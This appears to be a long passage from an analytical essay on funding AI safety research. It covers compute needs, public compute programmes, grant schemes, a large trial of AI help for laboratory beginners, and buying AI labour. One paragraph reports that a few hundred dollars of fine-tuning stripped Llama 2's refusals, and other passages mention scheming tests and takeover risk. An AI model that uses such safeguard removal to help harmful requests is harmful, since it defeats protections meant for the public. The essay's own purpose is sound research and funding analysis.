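Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle whether compute would be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements, which favours the sceptics. A reader of the essay's forum version objected that a low elasticity of substitution would have made AI companies spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and that this seems plainly false. The objection works against the version of the model that uses raw compute, but it fails if the relevant input is large experiments, which have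 become more expensive.

For safety research, the right version probably depends on the work. Researchers studying how a small model represents facts can use cheap compute to try more ideas. But testing whether a safeguard still works on the most capable systems may require a few very expensive runs, in which case Whitfill and Wu's first answer offers little reassurance.

Funders could find out more directly how well compute substitutes for researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A funder with dozens of grantees could do this soon. Asking about ten times the compute as well would help, because the effects of doubling it are too similar for managers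 to tell apart reliably. In the model, doubling compute raises output by 18% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 26% if it is 2.

Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries, and its grant to Resolution covers both. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* goes much further. Its author works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for scheming. The proposed grants start with $3 million for compute and $2 million for staff and overheads, and could end with $100 million and $8 million respectively. The final split makes sense only if AI labour can do most of the work that people would otherwise do.

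Kinds of spending differ in their elasticity and in how much they rely on scarce people. A stockpile of masks needs hardly any AI safety researchers, so a shortage of researchers wouldn't limit it much. The doubt is whether masks would reduce the risk enough to justify $3 billion. Security work can draw on a large profession, but it also needs people who know which parts of an AI company an attacker would target. A developer of a new chip feature can use money to hire engineers, but money may not be enough to persuade buyers to adopt it. The dispute between the two sides therefore depends on how well purchases can substitute for scarce people, which has to be settled separately for each area.

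## Whether computing power limits safety research outside the AI companies

Computing power is among the easiest things for a donor to buy, but buying it helps only if researchers are short of it. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that quickly do the arithmetic behind AI models. People measure it in chip-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. The number a safety researcher needs depends on the experiment.

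### What the experiments need

Safety research costs least when it only requires running a finished model. A researcher who wants to know whether a model lies under pressure can pay its developer for each query or download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Running a downloaded model requires enough chips to hold all of its weights in memory. At two bytes per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs 25 such chips.

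Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. It takes more memory than running the model, because the chips also have to store how each parameter should change and a running record of earlier changes. The standard method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 14 chips for the 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers often reduce the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, which takes only a few chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lists a project showing that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

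Interpretability research requires a model's weights and a record of its internal activity as it processes text. Studying a small model this way takes little computing power, but building tools to decode a large one can require running it over billions of words.

Training a model from scratch gives researchers the most control. They can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data and see what the model can still do. A university can afford to do this with small models, but training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In the same article, Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, says that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

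A group with four good chips can therefore run and adapt medium-sized models and study the inner workings of small ones. It would have to rent more chips to run the largest open-weight models, and it can't train a model close to the leading ones.

### What $100 million would buy

The pseudonymous list of ways to spend large sums put the ceiling for safety researchers' compute at $100 million a year. At $3 per chip-hour, that buys about 33 million chip-hours, enough to run 3,800 chips continuously for a year. The price varies with the chip and the length of the contract. The same budget would run 5,700 chips at $2 an hour, but only 2,300 at $5.

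Owning chips can cost less than renting them. Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, and it has 5,448 chips. If they all ran nonstop for five years, the purchase price would be £0.94 per chip-hour, less than half the $3 rental price. Any electricity and staff costs not included in the £225 million would add to that. No machine is used that heavily, and chips lose much of their value within five years as faster ones arrive.

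Whether 33 million chip-hours is a lot depends on who uses them. They would fill two weeks on a 100,000-chip cluster of the kind that trains leading models, or give 1,000 researchers nearly four more chips each for a whole year.

### What researchers said in 2022

The best-known evidence that compute isn't the main constraint is *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET ran the survey mostly in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. It collected about 31,000 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals or worked on AI in industry, and received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones, from fewer than 2% of the addresses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

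Respondents chose the project of theirs that had contributed most to their field and rated what had made it succeed. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first spend the money on researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first spend it on compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of people or data more often than for lack of compute.

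Some of the other answers suggest that a lack of compute does limit research. Three-quarters of respondents had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they lacked compute, though 43% had never turned one down for that reason. Academics reported about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, but their chips may have been slower. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

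Heavy users of compute were the exception. They worried more about having enough in future, and academics with the largest projects worried most. According to CSET's own report on the survey, heavy users also chose compute more often as their first budget priority. Gelles and colleagues thought people who needed a lot of compute might have moved into fields that use it, and warned that offering more to everyone could mostly benefit those who already had plenty.

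The survey covered AI research in general and included no questions about safety. It also predates the models most safety researchers now study. In 2022 a specialist in robotics or computer vision could do good work without using a large language model, but that is much less true of someone who studies whether AI agents deceive their users.

### Four chips each, by choice or by necessity

Later figures suggest that most researchers still have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 6,000 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences and surveyed 229 first authors.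 The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. Those numbers barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while papers on such models grew from 2% to 35% of all papers at the conferences.

Papers often understate how much computing power the research used. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with what their authors reported, and in 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly because some experiments went unpublished.

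A sceptic can read this as a field that manages well on four chips. Two of the CSET researchers explained it differently in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They thought academics with little compute had stopped worrying about it because they had already chosen subfields and projects that didn't need much. More compute could still let people solve problems they can't solve now. A survey about current projects would miss most of that benefit because it asks people who have already adapted.

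One respondent to the 2022 survey deliberately picked projects that needed little compute and saw "several lifetimes worth" of them. A general AI researcher loses little by doing that, but a safety researcher may be unable to study the question they started with, because a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a system that can recognise a test or plan around the safeguard. Many safety questions can still be studied with little compute, but nobody has shown that they are the most important ones.

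Evidence on whether more computing power leads to better research is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power published more heavily cited work, but the number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations. Well-equipped institutions also have famous names and strong students, so computing power may explain only part of the difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from papers at leading language-processing conferences. Both results are consistent with computing power helping some projects and being wasted on others. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

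People inside the companies seem to want more computing power than they have. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, told Fortune (2026) that his researchers' main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs, and he now spends much of his time trying to get them. His teams work on graphics, speech and simulation, so their demand is weak direct evidence about safety research. Employees also don't pay for the chips they request, and people usually ask for more of what they get free. Still, these researchers have far more compute than any university and keep finding uses for it.

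The gap in computing power between company researchers and outsiders also varies more than the companies' totals suggest. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 NVIDIA H100 chips in the same week of 2024 that Meta announced one of 350,000. But Meta's researchers didn't get all 350,000 for their experiments. Some company employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more computing power than academics, although many researchers believe that serious work on leading models requires a job in industry.

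### What researchers can already get free

Safety researchers outside the AI companies can supplement their budgets with free compute from governments, universities, nonprofits and chipmakers. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with 1,360 H100-class chips between them, plus several with older chips. Researchers in other sciences share some of these machines.

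Applicants to NAIRR must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, finish their project within 12 months and publish what they produce. Safety projects fit well because the programme's priorities include interpretability, security and trust. Proposals can be up to three pages long. NAIRR decides within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Hao and colleagues found that the median project lasted about four months, so a researcher could wait nearly as long for computing access as the project takes. NAIRR now also offers smaller start-up awards, which it decides on within two weeks.

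By spring 2025 the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Allen and Taufer put the total after two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators. Commercial supply has been less dependable, with cloud services from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA all paused in January 2026.

Recent American money has gone largely into making existing chips easier to use. According to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), a new operations centre will receive $35 million over five years to run a single portal, train users and coordinate suppliers. The NSF has also announced $100 million for regional hubs. It will pay for coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists contribute to the computers. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that the House of Representatives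 passed a bill with $30 million for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Even if all of that went on chips at $3 an hour, it would buy only 10 million chip-hours, shared among every field of American science. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, though MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators reintroduced a bill this year to give it one.

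Britain has concentrated its supply in fewer places. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes Isambard-AI, as well as a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips and a plan to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, including some working on the safety of leading models. Every call for access drew more demand than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Users pay nothing, however, so it is unclear how many would still want the chips at $3 an hour.

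The largest British awards came through the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. It offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, about a quarter of what $100 million would buy at $3 per GPU-hour. Its priorities were AI for scientific discovery and fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. They did not include AI safety, though a safety project might have qualified as work on new algorithms. The government can interrupt a project if an urgent national need arises.

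Some programmes also provide computing power specifically for safety research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, leads the Alignment Project, which awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and can add cloud computing and credits for querying companies' models. The Center for AI Safety has a free cluster of 256 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, with staff to help users. In September 2025 it accepted new outside applications only from people who already had safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The cluster stops jobs after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and its scheduling software gives low priority to jobs that need many chips. Before conference deadlines, users may be unable to reserve any chips.

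The table below shows how much computing power one project can get from several other programmes. UKRI, the British research funding agency, runs the Gateway route. The Harvard Gazette describes the Harvard award, and the NVIDIA figure comes from *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications. Chips differ in speed, so the values are only rough.

| Programme | Who can apply | Largest award | Value at $3 an hour |
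|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Researchers in Britain, especially first-time users | 10,000 hours over 3 months (about 5 chips running nonstop) | $30,000 |
| UK Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized British organisations | 20,000 hours over 3 months (9 chips) | $60,000 |
| NVIDIA academic grant | Academics in robotics, telecoms and a few other fields | 30,000 hours (3 chips for a year) | $90,000 |
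| Harvard's Kempner Institute | Harvard faculty | 64 chips for 30 days | $138,000 |
| UK open access call, 2026 | Researchers and developers in Britain | 1.4 million hours over 6 or 12 months (160 chips for a year) | $4.2 million |

A researcher who needs another $30,000 of compute and can wait three months has a fair chance of getting it free. There are far fewer options between about $150,000 and several million dollars, and the one large award in the table came through a competition designed for other sciences. A donor's money probably adds most in that range. It would also help people whom public programmes exclude because of where they live or work, and those who can't wait.

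Donors can give researchers computing power without building a cluster. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) describes commercial cloud computing as technically good enough for leading research but often too expensive for academics. It also notes that renting suits people who need many chips for a short time. A grant that pays the cloud bill would solve the price problem without leaving the donor with thousands of ageing chips.

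### Engineers, access and permission

A grant of chip-hours may achieve little if nobody in the group can use them. Spreading one job across dozens of chips takes engineering skills that many academics have never learned, and somebody has to keep the software working after the student who wrote it leaves. In the CSET survey, one respondent said that moving to a government machine would require technical staff to manage the move. Allen and Taufer say that researchers at universities with little administrative support spend their own time on applications and reporting.

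Money can fix much of this staffing problem, since many engineers know how to run clusters. University pay scales are one obstacle, but a nonprofit that serves many groups can pay more. Small sums sometimes matter too. In an older online discussion about a shared cluster for alignment researchers, one participant described people who were offered free time on Google's chips worth more than $50,000 a month but never used it, because they couldn't cover less than $500 a month in related cloud charges.

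Access to the companies' own models is harder to buy than computing power. NAIRR includes services from Anthropic and OpenAI, but ordinary users of these services see only the model's output. Interpretability researchers need to see its internal activity, and other safety work may need unreleased versions. AI governance experts who submitted evidence to Britain's *Future of compute review* asked for both more academic compute and access to trained models, which suggests they did not expect compute alone to be enough.

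Researchers outside the AI companies usually use open-weight models in place of closed ones. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they studied. A method that works on an open model may well work on a closed one, but outsiders can't confirm this, because the closed model may have had different training and safeguards.

A few outside researchers have been given internal access at AI companies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on a project with employee-level access to Anthropic's models. He thinks the arrangement could be a very good model for safety research, partly because people who work for another organisation may avoid some conflicts of interest. A donor could pay such a researcher's salary, but the company decides whom to admit, and more compute on an outside cluster would not have provided the same access.

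Greenblatt also had to accept confidentiality obligations. Such terms protect trade secrets, and they can give a company some control over what outsiders publish about its product. They may also conflict with the conditions of public compute, since NAIRR requires users to make their results openly available. A researcher can avoid both problems by studying open models on rented chips, but those are not the systems that most people use.

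### Whether costly experiments are worth it

In 2026 members of the effective altruism movement argued online about when an experiment costs too much. One member asked whether safety research could still count as effective giving if it spent $5,000, $10,000 or $50,000 on compute, sums that could save lives through global health charities. This member had heard of projects that spent as much as a high yearly salary on compute within a month, or even days, and argued that organisations think hard before they create a job but may approve an expensive experiment with little thought about how the result would reduce risk.

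Others found the amounts too small to worry about. One replied that a researcher's time usually costs far more than $10,000, so a project that isn't worth $10,000 of compute probably isn't worth the researcher's time either. This argument holds for smaller compute budgets. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $50,000 pays for two months of their work. The same amount buys about 17,000 chip-hours at $3 each, or 23 chips for a month, which is plenty for most fine-tuning. The argument is weaker when the compute budget exceeds the researcher's salary, and the demand for a clear reason beforehand seems fair in those cases.

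Another participant would have given almost nothing for such experiments, whatever they cost. This person argued that AI companies already run many of them, and that the experiments can't address the central danger, which is that an AI's abilities may suddenly grow far beyond the conditions in which anyone tested its behaviour. If that is right, even free chips would be nearly worthless. Most technical safety researchers work on the assumption that it is at least partly wrong, and cheaper compute won't resolve the disagreement.

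Even for someone who expects experiments to help, hiring more researchers can raise output more than buying more chips. Four chips running all year at $3 an hour cost about $105,000, so a researcher who costs $300,000 and has four chips costs $405,000, 26% of it for compute. Raising the number of chips to 40 costs another $946,000 a year. In the previous section's model, with a 26% weight on compute, this would raise the researcher's output to 1.3 times its old level if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and to 2.4 times if it is 2. The same $946,000 would pay for 2.3 more researchers with four chips each, and if they were equally good, total output would be 3.3 times the old level.

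In this example, hiring is therefore a better use of money than compute whenever equally good people are available, and compute becomes attractive only because they often aren't. Even then, $100 million a year would give only about 105 researchers 36 extra chips each, so a funder would need to know whether the field has that many people with experiments that need them. The model also averages over projects, and a researcher whose experiment won't run on four chips may gain far more than 2.4-fold from having 40. The heavy users in the 2022 survey are the obvious people to ask first, because they already knew what they would do with more compute.

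## Large experiments and research programmes

Experiments can be expensive for reasons other than computing power. Some safety questions can't be answered cheaply, because a small study would produce results that might be due to chance or would test something other than the actual concern. These questions include whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, how training makes a model misaligned (inclined to pursue goals its developers didn't intend), and what AI agents can do when they work for days without help.

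### Why some experiments cost millions

A trial with human participants has to be large when success is rare. Suppose 7% of beginners can finish a difficult laboratory procedure using only the internet. If a researcher tests ten beginners, gives AI to five of them, and AI makes no difference, there is about an even chance that nobody finishes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the success rate to 14%, the researcher needs about 235 people in each group, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. Many small studies could pool their participants if they all used the same tasks and scoring, but they would need as many people in total.

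Studies of misalignment are expensive when they require training models from scratch. To test whether one part of the training data causes misalignment, a researcher has to train the model with and without it. Each version has to be trained several times, because models trained the same way can behave differently by chance. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 29,000 hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, or $87,500 at $3 an hour. Training ten versions three times each would cost $2.6 million. Many questions need only fine-tuning, which is far cheaper, but fine-tuning can't show how a model would have turned out if it had never seen the data.

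Human labour accounts for much of the cost of long tests of AI agents. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do a week's work has to measure how well skilled people do the same work. With 50 tasks of 40 hours each, three people per task and pay of $100 an hour, the human comparison alone costs $600,000. The evaluator can reuse the comparison for later models until the tasks become easy for those models.

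### Beginners in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them could use only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The virus participants tried to make cannot reproduce on its own.

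Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner, compared with 55% of the other group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

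The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence about a moderate one.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one of its researchers helped lead the trial. The cost was about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 470 people would cost nearly $6 million if spending rose in proportion. It would probably cost less, since METR describes most of the costs as fixed. For comparison, METR puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology test questions for AI models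 at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they tested beginners on computers, using eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure the difference between answering questions and handling cells. But someone who had seen only the computer study would probably have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than it did.

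Most experts expected that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%.

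Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and re-estimated the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, as 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. They had also considered a scenario in which a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate for that scenario was 0.7%.

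These changes in forecasters' beliefs did not themselves make an outbreak less likely. A trial reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, for example by strengthening a model's safeguards after a bad result or redirecting effort after a good one. METR points out that safeguards take months to build, so companies need to start on them before a trial shows that they are urgent. Nobody has measured how much this trial changed what any company or government did.

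### Programmes that fund many projects at once

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. The fund began with just over £15 million and reached £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages £450,000 a project.

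The UK's £15 million alignment project added substantially to the field's funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024.

Several of the new grantees are established professors in other subjects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make a model's final behaviour easier to predict. Recruiting people like these is one way round the shortage of senior researchers, since they already know how to run a research group. They may still need help choosing problems that matter for safety. AISI offers its own alignment researchers as advisers, but this takes up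 some of the field's scarce research time.

The money moved at the pace of an ordinary government grant. Applications closed on 10 September 2025. UK AISI's *How to apply* set out a timetable ending in November, but the awards came out on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. AISI also pays monthly in arrears, so grantees must cover their costs first. There are no public figures for how much of the £27 million they have spent. Ten months after the awards, it is too early to expect many finished results.

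AISI first promised another round for summer 2026, but the current version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted proposals that went unfunded will therefore probably have no second round to enter this year. At the average grant size, funding all of them would cost about £18 million. Expert reviewers have already assessed these proposals in depth, so a donor could fund them without taking much more of anyone's time, provided AISI and the applicants agreed to share the reviews. Reviewers presumably rated them below the 60 winners, but AISI hasn't published scores that would show by how much.

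Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed to new applicants in April 2025, was larger and less restrictive. It listed 21 research areas, and Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million in five months, or substantially more if enough good applications came in. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and pay for anything from access to AI models to a new research organisation. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who then sent a full proposal could expect a final decision within about two months.

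Coefficient described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for safety funding, but unfortunately it has not released the number of applications or awards. The technical team gave more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a fellowship with the team. If the call spent what Coefficient planned, it supplied about a quarter of that total, and the rest came from other grants, such as support for existing organisations.

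Demand seems to have exceeded what the staff could handle. Coefficient Giving's team described "having to aggressively triage" promising proposals in a late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. It hoped new staff would let it reopen the call, perhaps permanently. FAR.AI, which distributes a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving to other researchers, ran into the same limit. According to its *Grantmaking*, it considers only people nominated by trusted experts because it can't evaluate more.

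Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a partner in the Alignment Project and runs its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme's director chose one goal, mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave in particular uses, and funds teams to work on different parts of it. Concentrating the money on a single idea saves effort if the idea is right but increases the loss if it is wrong.

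Two smaller schemes help show the scale of these figures. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes a competition for research on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists awards from a fund run by an industry body that leading AI companies set up.

| Programme | Applications | Grants | Total | Size of grant |
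|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | £27M | £50,000 to £1M, average £450,000 |
| Coefficient's technical call | no figure | no figure | about $40M planned | $50,000 to $5M |
| AISI systemic safety grants | over 300 | 20 | at most £4M | up to £200,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, one cohort | no figure | 11 | over $5M | average over $450,000 |

AISI turned away about 93% of applicants in both of its competitions. This is limited evidence of unmet need, because an open call with a short first stage attracts many applicants who have little to lose. The 41 shortlisted proposals are better evidence, and funding all of them would take less money than Coefficient's technical team gave away in an average quarter of 2025.

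### Whether large projects save senior people's time

The usual argument for large projects is that they use scarce people more efficiently than many small grants do. This is plausible for grantmakers, since one $5 million proposal takes less time to read than a hundred $50,000 proposals. The saving is biggest when the grantmaker already knows the organisation well.

Creating a large project from nothing is slower than funding a submitted proposal, as Muehlhauser noted in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, but Coefficient Giving has chosen to do more of it anyway. It closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 and moved staff towards filling gaps, according to its *Request for Proposals* for that field. This makes sense if the projects staff create are much better than the ones submitted, but it means saving time isn't the funder's main aim.

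Open calls also take applicants' time, which funders don't pay for. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent two days on a proposal, that adds up to more than six working years. Coefficient's 300-word first stage is an easy way to reduce that loss.

How much of research leaders' time a large experiment saves depends on the kind of experiment. The laboratory trial cost at most $475,000 for each year of work by a core team member, only somewhat more than the figure of about $300,000 assumed earlier for ordinary safety research. The training study described above, with three researchers and $2.6 million of computing power, would cost $3.5 million, or nearly $1.2 million per researcher. A funder with plenty of money and few people should therefore find training studies easier to expand than human trials, though that doesn't make them more useful.

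Large human trials are better justified, because small ones often can't answer the question. Hong and colleagues found few earlier hands-on laboratory studies, and those were either short or had ten participants or fewer. If success rates in those studies were as low as in the 2025 trial, researchers could have learned very little from most of them about whether AI helps people finish.

Even so, METR names talent as the main barrier to more trials, above all people who are excellent at operations, and wants funders to build permanent teams. It suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year. At $1.9 million each, two a year would cost $3.8 million. Ten teams each running two a year would cost $38 million, about 2% of what philanthropists are giving to AI safety in 2026. Finding ten teams of four would be harder than finding the money. Many people in medical research run trials for a living,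 so this shortage may be easier to fix than the shortage of people who can choose good alignment problems.

Some large programmes compete for the same leaders. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began and now leads Resolution. Adding up both programmes' funding therefore overstates how much experienced leadership the field has.

Funders can lose less money on the wrong leader by paying in stages. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funder and researchers agree beforehand on a result that would justify the next, larger payment. Staged funding would also suit human trials. A first payment could fund a test of 40 or 50 beginners without AI, to find out how many succeed, before anyone decides how large the full trial should be. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts, but the tasks still proved much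 harder than they had expected, and they now suggest that future studies may need larger pilots.

### Results that go out of date

METR counted four new leading models released during the laboratory trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that the newest AI could do. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as suggesting wrong DNA sequences, and people may also have become better at using them. Several rounds of stronger models have appeared since the trial, so its results are now better evidence about the models of 2025 than those of 2026.

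The result for people without AI should remain useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many beginners could complete the tasks unaided. The trial put the figure at about 7%, and later teams can compare it with the results of people using new models, preferably with a fresh control group to check that nothing else has changed. They can also reuse the tasks, scoring rules and safety procedures, so a second trial should be quicker.

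METR proposes running regular trials to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory, and relying on those tests for models released between trials. This works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Studies of how training causes misalignment may go out of date more slowly because they examine a process rather than one company's latest product. But a result from a 7-billion-parameter model might not hold for a model a hundred times larger, and repeating the study at that size would cost far more than most donors could pay.

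AI companies can afford large training studies and may run them first, so the value of funding an outside study depends on what it would add. An outside team could publish embarrassing results that a company might withhold, and it would be independent of the company whose product it studies. These advantages are worth little if the team has to use a small model that nobody worries about.

Companies are less likely to be the first to run human trials. METR notes that they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, far less time than a trial takes. They did help pay for this one through the Frontier Model Forum, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists as one of three funders. Active Site, a small nonprofit, ran the trial.

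The largest gap is in research on people who already have some skill. METR thinks it is possible to test whether AI helps teams of experts design new biological or chemical weapons, but much harder than running trials with beginners. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs careful oversight. METR wants pilot studies to begin now, because working out how to run such a trial safely could take longer than the trial itself.

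## Paying for AI systems to do safety research, and whether to save for it

The shortage of researchers would matter much less if donors could buy research from AI systems. An AI agent works for as long as somebody pays for its computing power, and a donor who wants a thousand more doesn't have to recruit or train anyone. Some people therefore expect AI labour to absorb far more money than any other kind of safety spending, perhaps tens of billions of dollars.

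Most of them are thinking of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. AI systems could then do most of the safety research too, and how much they did would depend on who was paying.

### What saved money might buy

The July estimate put good extra grants today at about 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points) of AI takeover risk averted per billion dollars. It also covered investing the money and later spending it on compute during an intelligence explosion, for experiments and training runs as well as AI labour. Each billion dollars invested today would then avert about 4 basis points if it grew as fast as the average donor's savings. For someone who invests better, the guess is about 10.

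On these numbers, AI labour starts out as a worse use of money than ordinary grants, but the commentator thought it would still look very good after tens of billions of dollars had been spent on it. On the earlier curve of halving returns, ordinary grants fall to 10 basis points per billion dollars once the field spends $2.4 billion a year, and to 4 once it spends $6 billion a year.

The same commentator calculated that about $7 billion, set aside today, could fund AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This assumes that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while savings double each year. The amount needed today to cover each year's spending is then 80% of the amount for the year before, for a total of 1.5/ln(1/0.8), or $6.7 billion. The commentator expected more than $100 billion to become available and would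 tentatively spend most of it on compute.

All of these figures are guesses, and the commentator called the compute estimate very unstable. In an intelligence explosion, donors might not be able to buy compute at all, or might use it badly. The companies with the best chips and models would have their own uses for them, and governments and investors would also be bidding. A donor could try to reserve capacity years ahead, but a company racing its rivals would have a strong reason to break the contract. Few people have worked on how to secure the compute, which is partly why the commentator thinks this is one of the best questions to work on now.

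### Research that a benchmark can score

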